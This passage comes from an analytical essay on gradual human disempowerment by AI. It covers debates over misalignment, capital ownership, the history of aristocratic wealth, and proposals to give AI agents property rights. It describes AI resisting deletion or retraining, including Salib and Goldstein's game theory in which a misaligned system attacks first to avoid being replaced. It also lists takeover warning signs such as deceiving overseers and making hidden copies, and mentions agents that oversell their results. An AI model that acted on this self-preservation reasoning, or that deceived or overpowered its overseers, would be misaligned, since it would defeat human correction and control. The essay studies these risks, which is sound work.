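Davidson also doubts that AI systems would remain only slightly misaligned for long, because millions of them could work on the alignment problem at great speed. If they were honest enough to make progress, each generation would be more trustworthy than the last. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, they would be seeking power, and the danger would be a takeover. He allows that mild misalignment could persist if the systems were simply not motivated to help, or if alignment became harder as AI became more capable. He regards this version of gradual disempowerment as coherent and worth some consideration.

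#### AI that serves an institution

Kulveit answered that Davidson's claim depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wishes reasonably well, he thinks people could still lose their influence without misalignment or a concentration of power. He would accept the claim if "aligned" meant something far more demanding, such as carrying out what humanity would want after full reflection.

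Kulveit's main reason is that institutions will have AI systems aligned with the institution itself, and perhaps not with any person in it. He thinks the people nominally in charge of a state or large company often serve it more than they control it. If government AI served the state in general, people would approve decisions without making them. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

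Kulveit (2025) made a related argument in an earlier post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that faithfully represents them, but companies and states have agents too and can pay for stronger ones. Today somebody who sues a large company faces better lawyers, but both sides still think with human brains, so a clever individual may win. A cheap AI model might have much less chance against the most expensive one. A company's agents could also share information and follow one plan, while individuals' agents would serve people who disagree with each other. Kulveit acknowledges that it is unclear how much a difference in AI ability would affect the outcome of negotiations between agents. His research group tried to study this experimentally but had to scale back the work for lack of money.

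Davidson replied by asking why the heads of government wouldn't foresee the problem and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that really served the state would ignore the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

A pensions regulator might use an AI system that follows the law and forty years of internal guidance. Each new minister might change a few rules and leave after two years, without understanding the guidance well enough to redirect the system as a whole. The system would still be obeying the regulator, yet no living person would have chosen what it does. Large bureaucracies already work a little like this, so Kulveit's reply is plausible. But parliament could still rewrite the law, so Davidson would be right to ask what makes the loss of influence permanent.

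Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whom the system is supposed to serve. It is aligned with the regulator but may be misaligned with the minister and the pensioners. The example therefore shows that people can lose influence even when AI obeys whoever deploys it, but it doesn't rule out the broader claim that they lose influence only when AI fails to serve some actual group of people. Davidson moves towards this broader claim when he says that the gradual account is most useful in worlds where AI stays somewhat misaligned, or where people know how to align AI but choose not to align it with human interests and truthfulness.

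#### Deals that people make knowingly

One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the same discussion that people might knowingly build power-seeking systems even if they could build safer ones. A company owner might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI take over the company afterward and do what it wants. Once some owners had accepted, others would need similar deals to keep up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a related argument about states. It predicts that systems that do not put power first will lose influence to systems that do, which could be catastrophic even if the systems are aligned.

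Davidson thought the hundred-year deal involved misalignment, and the co-author denied it. The co-author seems to be right, at least with respect to the owner, because the AI does exactly what the owner agreed to. But the example is awkward for anyone who wants to drop the language of takeover, because it ends with an AI that seeks power and gets it, even though the owner sold it the right to do so.

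David Krueger, another co-author of the original paper, describes a subtler bargain. An aligned system might honestly tell its user that it could build a successor with only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, but that the user would win if it was. If rival systems are making similar offers to their own users, refusing could mean losing. If the user has to accept seven such offers, and the gambles are independent, the chance that every successor is aligned is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. The disaster would still come from a misaligned system, so Davidson's claim survives, but starting with an aligned system would not have prevented it.

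#### Safety that costs too much

The co-author who described the hundred-year deal gave as a "true objection" that safe systems may perform much worse than unsafe ones. Researchers would then have a solution to alignment, but competition would prevent people from using it. The co-author acknowledges that the harm in this case comes from misalignment, but attributes it to competition instead of a failure of research.

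Much depends on whether making AI safe puts developers at a disadvantage once or with every new model. If an aligned system requires a single six-month delay, a few leading companies might agree to wait. If every later model must also be slower or less capable to be safe, the careful companies fall further behind each year, and any agreement between them has to last indefinitely. Nobody yet knows which is more likely.

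The same co-author called reliance on misalignment "an extremely weak condition" because, in that author's view, current systems are not aligned anyway. Some researchers do use "misalignment" broadly enough to cover current systems. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, applies the word to agents that do sloppy work, oversell their results or invent excuses for stopping early. If misalignment includes all of this, almost any future with AI will involve some of it, and Davidson's claim becomes true but uninformative.

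Davidson's claim therefore holds up well if "misalignment" means that AI fails to serve people in general, but much less well if it means that engineers failed to make AI obey. Kulveit and his co-authors do not explain in detail how everyone, including the most powerful, could permanently lose influence while well-informed people got what they wanted from their AI systems. Their replies do show that building obedient AI would not be enough, because people also have to choose whom it obeys and be able to afford to use it.

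The self-owning lamp-seller is hard to fit into this dispute. Whether a system is misaligned depends on the wishes of the people it answers to, and an agent that owns itself answers to nobody. It may buy up warehouses that people need without breaking a promise or disobeying an order.

### What the word "takeover" hides

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the gradual scenario does not require AI systems to be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude. He complains that the economist Tyler Cowen, in responding to the original paper, assumed that people would own and therefore control every AI system, and that any threat must come from AI systems coordinating with each other. If Mowshowitz has read Cowen correctly, the idea of a takeover can easily lead even a careful reader to misunderstand the argument.

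A gradual loss of influence might not include the kind of decisive event that people who expect a takeover may look for, such as a hacked power grid or an agent that refuses to shut down. Mowshowitz separates the time when people die from an earlier "point of no return", after which they have no plausible way to recover. That point could pass on an ordinary working day, when a city renews a contract or a ministry closes the last office whose staff knew how to do a job by hand.

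The word "takeover" also suggests a single machine with one goal. In Critch's story about automated companies, thousands of systems pursue different, dull business goals, and none has the goal of ruling anything. An inspector would find no secret plan in any of them, even as people lost their place in the economy.

Describing the danger as a robot takeover can also make it harder to see who benefits. Suppose a company replaces 4,000 call-centre workers with agents and raises its dividend. Saying "robots took the jobs" leaves out the directors who made the decision and the shareholders who received the money. The phrase "gradual disempowerment" can have the same effect. If people describe the process as one with nobody in charge, they may overlook a haulage company that paid for a campaign to repeal a law protecting drivers.

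"Takeover" is a good name for a seizure of power by AI systems. It is a poor name for the gradual process that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, and it is misleading when humans are giving the orders. The arguments for taking the danger of an AI seizure of power seriously do not depend on the gradual account being wrong.

### Capture by a few people

Solving alignment could increase the danger that people use AI to seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it assumes could dominate humanity. A misaligned AGI may disempower everyone, while an aligned one pursues the goals of certain humans, who could take control of everybody else. The paper suggests that no human can be trusted with that much power.

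Davidson distinguishes two ways a small group might gain such control. In a coup, people deliberately use AI to seize power illegitimately. In the slower version, owners and officials let markets and competition take their course, and everyone else loses their bargaining power. He thinks coups would concentrate power more extremely and are the greater concern, though he finds the slower version much more convincing than the idea that everyone would be disempowered.

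Many people already have very little influence over their governments, so capture would partly extend an old problem. But AI could make it worse. Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings depended on wealthy lords, who could depose them if they became unpopular enough. Automated soldiers, tax collectors and factories could free a ruler from that kind of dependence. A human ruler might still have children, fall ill or change course, so there would be some hope of reform that a hostile AI might not offer.

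It is uncertain whether the small group could keep its power. Davidson expects its members to coordinate. Kulveit's co-author replied that even people who would all gain from cooperating may fail to agree, because there is often no clearly correct way to divide the gains. When Davidson tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, he described a group that included hundreds of senior company staff, owners and officials, some of whom had persuaded themselves that nothing was wrong. He remained unconvinced, partly because he expects power to be more concentrated.

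### Comparing the three scenarios

The three scenarios could overlap. Erosion might put agents in charge of so many systems that a later seizure would be easy, and people who captured a state with AI might then lose control of the AI.

| | Seizure by AI | Erosion with no one in charge | Capture by a few people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Misaligned agents seek power and are able to take it | Competition rewards firms, states and audiences that replace people | The people who control AI no longer need others' work or consent |
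| **Warning signs** | Agents deceive overseers, make hidden copies of themselves or resist shutdown | People can no longer explain or overrule decisions, and the staff who could replace the agents disappear | AI forces or offices answer to individuals, while courts and elections stop limiting them |
| **Reversibility** | Probably very low afterwards | High at first, then lower as skills, property and bargaining power pass to AI | Low if the rulers need nobody else, though they may quarrel, die or reform |
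| **Remedy** | Alignment research, testing, tight limits on access and reliable shutdown | Agreements between competitors, and states that protect their citizens' influence | Divided control over AI, legal checks and agents that refuse unlawful orders |

The signs of erosion are the hardest to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that how much people use AI is a poor measure of whether they are losing influence. Even if AI writes all the code, programmers may be more powerful than before. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

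People can delegate work to AI systems without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A city council, for instance, need not understand how an agent plans the bus routes. It keeps the influence that matters if the buses run after it votes for a late service to the hospital. But if it votes three times and the timetable never changes, it has lost some of that influence, however helpful the agent's explanations are.

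Remedies for one scenario can make another worse. To keep AI from seizing power, a government might confine the most capable systems to a single laboratory. Inspectors would have fewer systems to watch, but whoever ran the laboratory would be very well placed to capture the state. Spreading the systems among hundreds of companies would reduce that danger but increase the competition that erodes human influence.

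Kulveit thinks that personal AI representatives would help somewhat, but that people also need something like a state that works to preserve their power as individuals. However, a state strong enough to restrain automated companies would also be worth capturing. Developers could reduce the risk of capture by building agents that refuse to help with a coup, but these agents would be less obedient to their owners, and someone would have to decide in advance which orders they should refuse.

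## The objection that people stay in charge because they own the capital

People get economic power from wages, but also from owning capital, meaning the land, buildings, machines and company shares that bring in an income. If AI systems take over the work, the money that employers used to pay in wages still has to go to somebody, most likely the owners of the machines.

Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If agents earn no wages, he argues, all income comes from capital and goes to the people who own it. They do not need to be good investors, since a capable AI can invest for them. If agents do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running an agent. Suppose an agent charges $10 for work that uses $1 of computing. Anyone with spare chips can run a copy and charge less, until the price is barely above $1. An agent that earns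 only its running costs cannot save to buy capital. If some agents still earn more than they need, Davidson thinks governments could easily tax that income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

He also sees no reason why competition would push people to let agents own anything. An owner can stay competitive by letting an agent make as much money as possible without supervision. Ines gains no advantage over other lamp shops by giving up her claim to the profit. Economic power might end up with very few people, but he expects humans to keep it.

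Ownership might even give people more control than it does now. Christiano points out in *Machine intelligence and capital* that whoever produces a machine can probably own and control it, which is not true of a worker. A factory owner today depends on employees who have their own plans and can leave.

### Five reasons why ownership might not last

The May 2024 essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* assumes, in Davidson's favour, that people own all the capital when advanced AI arrives, that change is peaceful, and that agents respect human property. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers it unwise to expect the last of these. Even under these assumptions, the essay predicts that people's share of the economy would shrink, and it gives five reasons.

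The kind of capital that earns the most can change. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories and railways then brought much higher returns, and industrialists who had started with far less overtook the landowners. Owners of computing power and AI systems might overtake the owners of today's assets in the same way. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of the poorer half of Americans, who could lose out because about half their wealth is in real estate, and a cheap house plays no part in making or running computers and robots.

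It is also hard to invest in the whole economy. Index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, while much of the growth in an upheaval comes from new ones, whose shares the public often cannot buy. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. One commenter on Davidson's post said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another replied that AI agents face legal barriers at least as strict. That seems right, so restricted access mainly explains why some people would get richer than others.

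The essay's most original argument is about value leakage, the part of new wealth that agents keep instead of passing to human owners. Suppose one person owns the only three warehouses in a town, and three self-owning agents want one each. A warehouse is worth $5,000 a month to the first agent, $6,000 to the second and $9,000 to the third. If the owner knew this, they could charge each agent its full amount and collect $20,000. Otherwise they have to set a single price. The best one is $5,000, which brings in $15,000 and leaves the agents with the other $5,000. According to the essay, feudal landlords lost little this way because they knew roughly what a field would yield and their tenants had nowhere else to go. Landlords could not judge what a factory would earn, so industrialists kept more of the gains.

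Davidson's point about copies weakens this argument. If anybody can copy the agent that values the warehouse at $9,000, the copies will bid against it until the rent is close to $9,000. The agent can keep paying much less than that only if it has something a copy would lack, such as years of private customer records. A commenter made a similar point to Davidson, noting that companies compete too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and build a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that agents' wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to their running costs, but thought they might come close.

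According to the essay, if agents keep even 1 per cent of the value, they will own a small part of the next generation of capital and then a growing part, so the original owners' share will keep falling. It falls faster when growth is rapid, because new capital soon far exceeds the old.

Finally, owners have limited control over managers. A manager works on one company all day, while an investor may hold shares in hundreds and understand none of them well. Investors can usually stop the worst abuses but do little else. According to the essay, their control will weaken further when the managers are AI systems that think faster than the owners and coordinate better with each other. People could therefore lose practical control of their companies long before they lose their shares.

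The essay's forecast is milder than its title suggests, with people living better than they do now while their relative power declines over many decades or even centuries. The essay also says that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent agents, and predicts that they will come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. This largely agrees with Davidson's view. Leakage and dilution reduce *humanity's* share only if some agents own themselves, because if every agent has a human owner, whatever one person fails to collect goes to another.

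### How quickly a share could shrink

Suppose that in each round agents take a fraction L of people's remaining share of total wealth, and that none of it returns. After n rounds, people keep (1 − L)ⁿ of their original share. Half of it is gone after about 69 rounds if L is 1 per cent, or about 14 if L is 5 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

How quickly people's share of wealth shrinks depends on how long a round lasts. In the essay, a round is an "economic generation", long enough for new capital to replace most of the old. If agents instead keep 1 per cent of each year's new wealth, in an economy that grows by 10 per cent a year, people's wealth still grows by 9.9 per cent, and their share takes about 760 years to halve. If agents kept 50 per cent of the new wealth, it would halve in about 15 years. The essay's guess is that established owners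 in today's economy keep less than half of new value, but the rest goes to other people, so this is weak evidence of how much AI agents would take. If agents keep even a small part of new wealth each year, people's share does eventually approach zero, but that could take longer than any economy has lasted.

The assumption that nothing returns to people is just as important. Agents might rent land from them, borrow from them and pay taxes. If 1 per cent of people's share passes to agents in each round and 4 per cent of the agents' share comes back, people's share settles at 80 per cent.

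Agents could also increase their share of wealth without further leakage, by saving or earning more than people do. In all but the last of these cases, people start with 99 per cent of the wealth and agents with 1 per cent.

| Case | Yearly growth of people's wealth | Yearly growth of agents' wealth | Result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 10%, and people spend 4 points of it | 6% | 10% | Agents draw level after about 124 years | Agents save more |
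| Agents earn 30%, and people reinvest their full 10% | 10% | 30% | Agents draw level after about 27 years | Agents earn more |
| As above, with a two-thirds tax on the agents' return | 10% | 10% | The split stays at 99 to 1 | The state can collect the tax |
| Agents start with nothing and save nothing | Any rate | None | People keep 100% | Competition holds agents' pay to their running costs |

The result about saving depends on the assumption that everyone saves at the same rate. Suppose the owners of a tenth of human wealth reinvest everything. Their 9.9 units then grow as fast as the agents' 1 unit, so the agents never catch up, even if everybody else spends freely. People would still own more than the agents, but after a century or two nearly all human wealth would belong to families and trusts that hardly ever spent anything.

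If agents earn 30 per cent and people earn 10, it is hard to explain why the gap would last for 27 years, because people would want to invest in whatever earned 30 per cent. Something would have to keep them out, such as agents that refuse to sell shares in themselves or businesses that need no outside money. People would also be nearly fourteen times richer by the time the agents caught up, so only their share of total wealth would have fallen.

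A tax stops the agents' gain only if the government can collect it. Another commenter warned Davidson that agents could blur the line between spending on themselves and spending on the business. An agent that wanted more computing power for itself could record the purchase as a cost of selling lamps and pay no tax on it. Capital can also move abroad. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. They calculate that this country would have twice as much as the other after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, but after only a year at 100 per cent. It therefore seems too strong to say that governments could "easily" tax agents, particularly in a fast-growing economy.

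### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The historical case for dilution rests on the decline of Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began. A Macmillan history textbook supports part of this account. Around 1850, over half of Britain's farmland still belonged to a few thousand families, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century. Industrialisation did little material harm to individual aristocrats, but as a class they had to make way for businessmen.

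Studies of British estates suggest that many landowners adapted well to new forms of capital. *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870-1935* (Rothery, 2007) examined gentry families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire during a long agricultural depression. Farm incomes and land values suffered, but the families kept their overall wealth by moving it out of land and into safer investments, without the index funds or AI advisers available to owners today.

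Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, tracked the wealth of hereditary peers using probate records, which give the value of what a person leaves at death. They found that the peers' decline began only after the First World War and had no link to farmland prices. The peers' wealth followed that of rich people in general, whose share of national wealth shrank over the twentieth century. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which also uses probate records, dates the serious decline to the Second World War. It found that peers' estates later regained their Victorian value, adjusted for inflation, but not relative to the rest of society.

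This timing fits poorly with the argument that new capital dilutes old capital. Britain had industrialised long before 1914, so dilution alone should have eroded the peers' relative wealth throughout the Victorian period. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes the decline mainly to outside forces tied to post-war politics and taxation. In 1920, for example, Britain raised its top rate of inheritance tax from 20 to 40 per cent. If that explanation is right, the aristocrats lost ground largely because other people used the state to take some of their wealth.

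The records do not rule out dilution, though. They begin in 1858, when industrialisation was already well under way, and they omit wealth in trusts. The government also kept giving peerages to rich businessmen, which hid some of the older families' losses. Average estates can also hide a fall in the peers' combined share of wealth. If the population doubles while the number of peers stays the same, each peer can remain as rich compared with the average person while the peers' combined share halves. Agents could multiply much faster than the Victorians did, so dilution could matter more for AI, provided the new agents owned something.

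The aristocracy is better evidence that owners can lose power while staying rich. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes much of the peers' loss of political influence to new parties and limits on the House of Lords, neither of which required taking away their shares.

### Whether faithful AI managers would solve the problem

Davidson's answer to the problem of weak control is that owners would have AI managers and advisers that really served them. A commenter on the 2024 essay argued that aristocrats would probably have kept their position if their share of the capital had come with an equal share of all industrialists and workers, devoted to making them richer.

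A human manager may pursue a grander office or an easier life, and shareholders cannot watch closely enough to prevent it. A faithful AI manager would have no such aims and could tell the owner truthfully what was happening. Faithful AI advisers could also move an owner's money into new kinds of capital early, much as Rothery's gentry moved out of land. If alignment makes AIs faithful to owners in this way, it removes most of the conflict between owners and managers.

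Owning the capital does not settle conflicts between owners. Suppose 200,000 people hold equal shares in a company that is deciding whether to build a data centre on farmland. Its AI manager can serve the shareholders as a body, but each of them has only one vote in 200,000, and those who invest through a fund may have no vote at all. The instruction they can most easily agree on is to make money. Rival companies will receive the same instruction from their own shareholders, so the economy may develop in much the same direction whoever owns it. An owner with a controlling stake could choose something else and accept lower profits, but most people don't have a controlling stake in any company.

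If the managers are not faithful, people could lose most of the value without losing legal ownership. Arguing against his own view, Davidson imagined that people could stay competitive only by using AI systems that diverted more than 99 per cent of the value to their own purposes. The systems would not need any legal right to own property. This scenario requires misaligned AI, though.

So an owner's real power depends heavily on alignment. With faithful managers, a billionaire could redirect a fortune at any time, and Davidson would be right that humanity had kept its economic power. But even then, someone with $4,000 in a pension fund would have an income from capital but hardly any more influence than before.

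### Formal ownership and real power

Kulveit's example of the British King also applies to ownership. Around the thirteenth century, the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money, whereas today the revenue is his only in name. Kulveit suggests that AI systems might similarly collect income in people's names while people have very little say in how it is raised or used. Ines might receive a monthly statement showing that she owns $2 million of a business, but be unable to change anything the business does or withdraw the money without ruining it.

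The reply is that kings lost their power through war, execution and the threat of both. If so, the monarchy is evidence that owners keep control until somebody forces them to give it up. But violence is only part of the explanation. Chapman University's *How Rulers Rule with Dr. Jared Rubin* observes that most accounts of the civil wars and the revolution of 1688 don't explain why Parliament was strong enough to win. Medieval kings had called Parliament only when they needed money, so something had strengthened it before the fighting began. *Why Monarchies Still Reign* adds that monarchies can become democracies while keeping the ruler in place, which makes them less likely than other autocracies to fall to revolutionary protest. Persuasion may also have helped. One of Davidson's commenters pointed out that most of the best writers were commoners, and that kings and nobles read their arguments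 for giving people more power and sometimes sincerely agreed.

Kings had to bargain because they needed other people's money and soldiers. The comparison therefore applies to owners who need something from agents they do not own, but not to owners who can rely on faithful agents of their own. If self-owning agents ran the power stations and the ports, for example, a human landlord would have to bargain with them much as a king bargained with Parliament.

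Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. Kulveit argued that this dependence would matter more after automation, and Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant answered that a worker who loses all her savings can keep earning, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good answer for anyone who lives on a single fund or a government payment, but a weaker one for an owner with assets in twenty countries.

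### What economists expect under full automation

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to owners. Trammell and Patel report that the capital share in developed countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. They argue that it has not risen indefinitely because workers are needed to use capital. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each one earns less and wages rise. Robots that can do all the work themselves would remove this limit because they would stay useful as they multiplied, and the capital share would approach 100 per cent.

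*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model that separates hardware from software. In the model, output depends on physical capital and on thinking, which either people or AI can do. If some essential tasks still need people, workers keep a substantial share of income in the long run. If AI can do every essential task, workers' share tends to zero, and so does the share that pays for AI software, because software can be copied to every available machine while chips and robots remain scarce. Almost all income then goes to whoever owns the hardware.

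This supports Davidson's view of agents' wages. An agent that only sold its intelligence would earn a vanishingly small share of income, however clever it was. To gain economic power, it would have to buy chips and robots.

Growiec and colleagues also consider a case in which autonomous AI controls its own earnings and accumulates physical capital alongside people, whose property it respects. They expect the share of capital that people own to shrink gradually towards zero. Inequality among people might even fall, because everyone would be living in the same stagnant part of a fast-growing economy.

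The prediction that the human share will shrink is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that people run their part of the economy with human thinking, perhaps helped by simple AI tools. If people could hire or own equally capable AI to run their factories, there would be no obvious reason for their part of the economy to stagnate. How much people and agents save is also deliberately left open in the model, so the shrinking share is an expectation rather than a result of the model. It rests on faster growth on the AI side, as in the earlier case of a 30 per cent return against 10.

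Others expect each person's share of wealth to stay fixed instead. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel think the richest would still gain a larger share, because they save more and have access to better investments. Trammell and Patel expect that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything will end up belonging to the people who are wealthiest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs.

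Trammell and Patel also give the clearest reason to doubt that dilution would continue. New fortunes have often gone to founders and early employees, which has kept old money from taking everything. Once the entrepreneurs are AI systems, themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", the old owners collect the new fortunes too. In a comment on their essay, a contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* predicted instead that AI systems would end up owning the capital and the human share would fall to roughly zero. Both predictions are reasonable given their assumptions, which differ on whether anyone would own the AI entrepreneurs.

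Even if Trammell and Patel are right, "people own the capital" would describe most people's position poorly. By their figures, the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public company shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

### What data would settle the matter

Labour's share of national income, the measure that gets the most attention, cannot show whether people are losing influence to AI agents. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that this share fell in the United States from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. The rest of national income in those years went to people and institutions, not to machines. The same paper argues that more automation would currently raise average wages while lowering labour's share. A rising capital share can also have causes other than automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026)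 cites work by Rognlie showing that housing and high mark-ups account for much of the measured rise.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the debate conflates several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much investment returns differ. Whether people keep the capital is a separate question that needs its own measurements. One useful measure is the fraction of automation profits that reaches households through their shares and other assets. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) sets this at 45 per cent for domestic households in its model. The remaining 55 per cent could still go to people, such as foreign shareholders, rather than to machines. Researchers would have to trace profits through companies, funds and foreign accounts to find out whether they reach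 people.

They would also need to know how much wealth is held by businesses that no person has a claim on, and whether those businesses earn and reinvest more than human-owned ones in the same trade. The amount of such wealth should be close to zero at present, because the law lets owners take whatever their AI systems earn. If Argentina allowed AI-run companies without shareholders, economists could compare their returns and savings with those of ordinary companies and replace the invented 10 and 30 per cent with measured values.

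Ownership records would still not show the value that unfaithful managers divert inside human-owned firms. To detect that, researchers could study how AI-run companies respond when their owners give an unwelcome instruction, such as to pay out a large dividend or close a profitable division. If the companies regularly delayed or found reasons to do something else, their owners would have less power than their shareholdings suggested.

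## The proposal to give AI agents property and contract rights

Letting AI agents keep their earnings could weaken people's hold on the economy, but some writers support it because they think it would make people safer. An agent whose owner may delete it tomorrow has very little to lose by attacking people, but it would have a lot to lose if it had savings and customers. Salib and Goldstein develop this argument with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

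The proposal concerns AI systems that are misaligned with their owners, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough that they might win a fight with humanity but might also lose. People can switch off weaker systems. A much stronger system could win while losing almost nothing, so legal rights would give it no reason to avoid a fight.

### Why both sides might attack

Under current law, the company that owns such a system may delete or retrain it, and has good reason to, since a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first, and people who realise that have a reason to attack even earlier.

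Salib and Goldstein assign numbers to the outcomes of this choice. Each side can attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims. In each cell, the first number is for the side that chooses the row, and the second is for the side that chooses the column.

| | Attack | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

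If people ignore the AI system, it gets 3,000 by ignoring them and 5,000 by attacking. If people attack, it gets nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by attacking. It does better by attacking in either case, and so do people, who face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

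A peace treaty between the two sides would not solve the problem, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AI system would not help either, since it already expects people to delete it.

People could promise not to delete the system and still make it work mostly for them, but Salib and Goldstein show that this works only for some payoffs. People would have to leave the system a payoff of more than 1,000, or it would rebel. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better by ignoring it. Both are possible if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. The promise would also be hard to believe, because every improvement in the system's treatment would leave people with less.

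These results depend on the assumed starting payoffs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat humanity as a single player. In practice, a company that deleted a dangerous system would get most of the benefit, while everyone would share the risk of retaliation. Other people would therefore have a reason to restrain a reckless company, but the model leaves this out.

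### How repeated trade changes the choice

Suppose an AI system offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, either side could take what it wanted and give nothing back. If a court would make whichever side cheated pay damages, both do better by keeping the bargain. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have private-law rights, above all the right to make contracts.

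In their model, each side gains 3 from every completed deal. That is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than 5,000. The choice then looks like this:

| | Attack | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Trade** | 0, 5000 | >5000, >5000 |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but it still does best by attacking if it expects an attack, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Peace and war are therefore both stable. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will go after the stag only if confident that the other will too.

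The more future trade is worth, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will trade. With these payoffs, if trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other will. If trade is worth 6,000, it needs to be just over 50 per cent sure, and at 10,000 about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, before any system is dangerous. Because people would be giving something up, AI systems would have reason to believe that people meant to cooperate.

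The model also assumes that both sides value distant gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more deals were needed. This is too optimistic, because if each deal is worth slightly less to a side than the one before, the total approaches a limit, however many deals follow. At 3 per deal, the total can exceed 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent from one deal to the next. With one deal a day, a side would have to value a gain a year away at no less than about 80 per cent of the same gain today. With one deal a week, the minimum would be about 97 per cent. Frequent trade is therefore much better at keeping the peace than occasional trade. A risk that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience.

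Trade also can't keep the peace if both sides know which deal will be their last. Both would plan to attack at that point, because they would have no later trade to lose, and each would then want to attack slightly before the other. This could become a serious problem if AI systems could predict when people would have nothing left to sell.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. This evidence is encouraging, but it all comes from trade between humans, who can't copy themselves to replace the other side's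 workers as AI agents could.

### The rights they would withhold

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some rights that people have. They would withhold the right to reproduce, because a system can copy itself almost instantly and the copies could soon outnumber people. They would also withhold the right to self-improvement, because people who expected a system to suddenly overtake them might break their other promises to it. AI systems would have no general right to privacy either, since secrecy would make it harder for people to judge a system's strength, and wars often begin when two sides disagree about who is stronger. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights.

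Under these rules, the agent that runs the lamp shop could use its profit to open a second shop, but it would need permission to start a copy of itself to run that shop.

If AI agents owned property, courts could also punish them by taking it away. The law could forbid agents to buy weapons or political influence, require them to report how they use their computing power, and fine them if they disobey. Salib and Goldstein think the fines should reflect how much an offence helps an agent become uncontrollable, even if the offence has not yet harmed anyone.

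Proponents accept that rights could make some AI systems more dangerous. A moderately powerful system might trade peacefully for years, buy more computing power, and attack once people could no longer resist. Proponents argue that rights would still do more good than harm. In their model, conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. But this argument depends on the prediction that war would otherwise happen. If people could keep such systems under control, or agree not to build them, rights would add an avoidable danger.

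### What people would have to sell

If peace depends on trade, people must have something that AI systems want. They could sell land and other resources, but only until the systems had bought what they needed. After that, people would have to sell their work.

People might find buyers for their work even if AI systems were better at every task, because people could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less of something else to do them than AI systems would. In a hypothetical example, an agent and a person can each design lamps or inspect them for safety.

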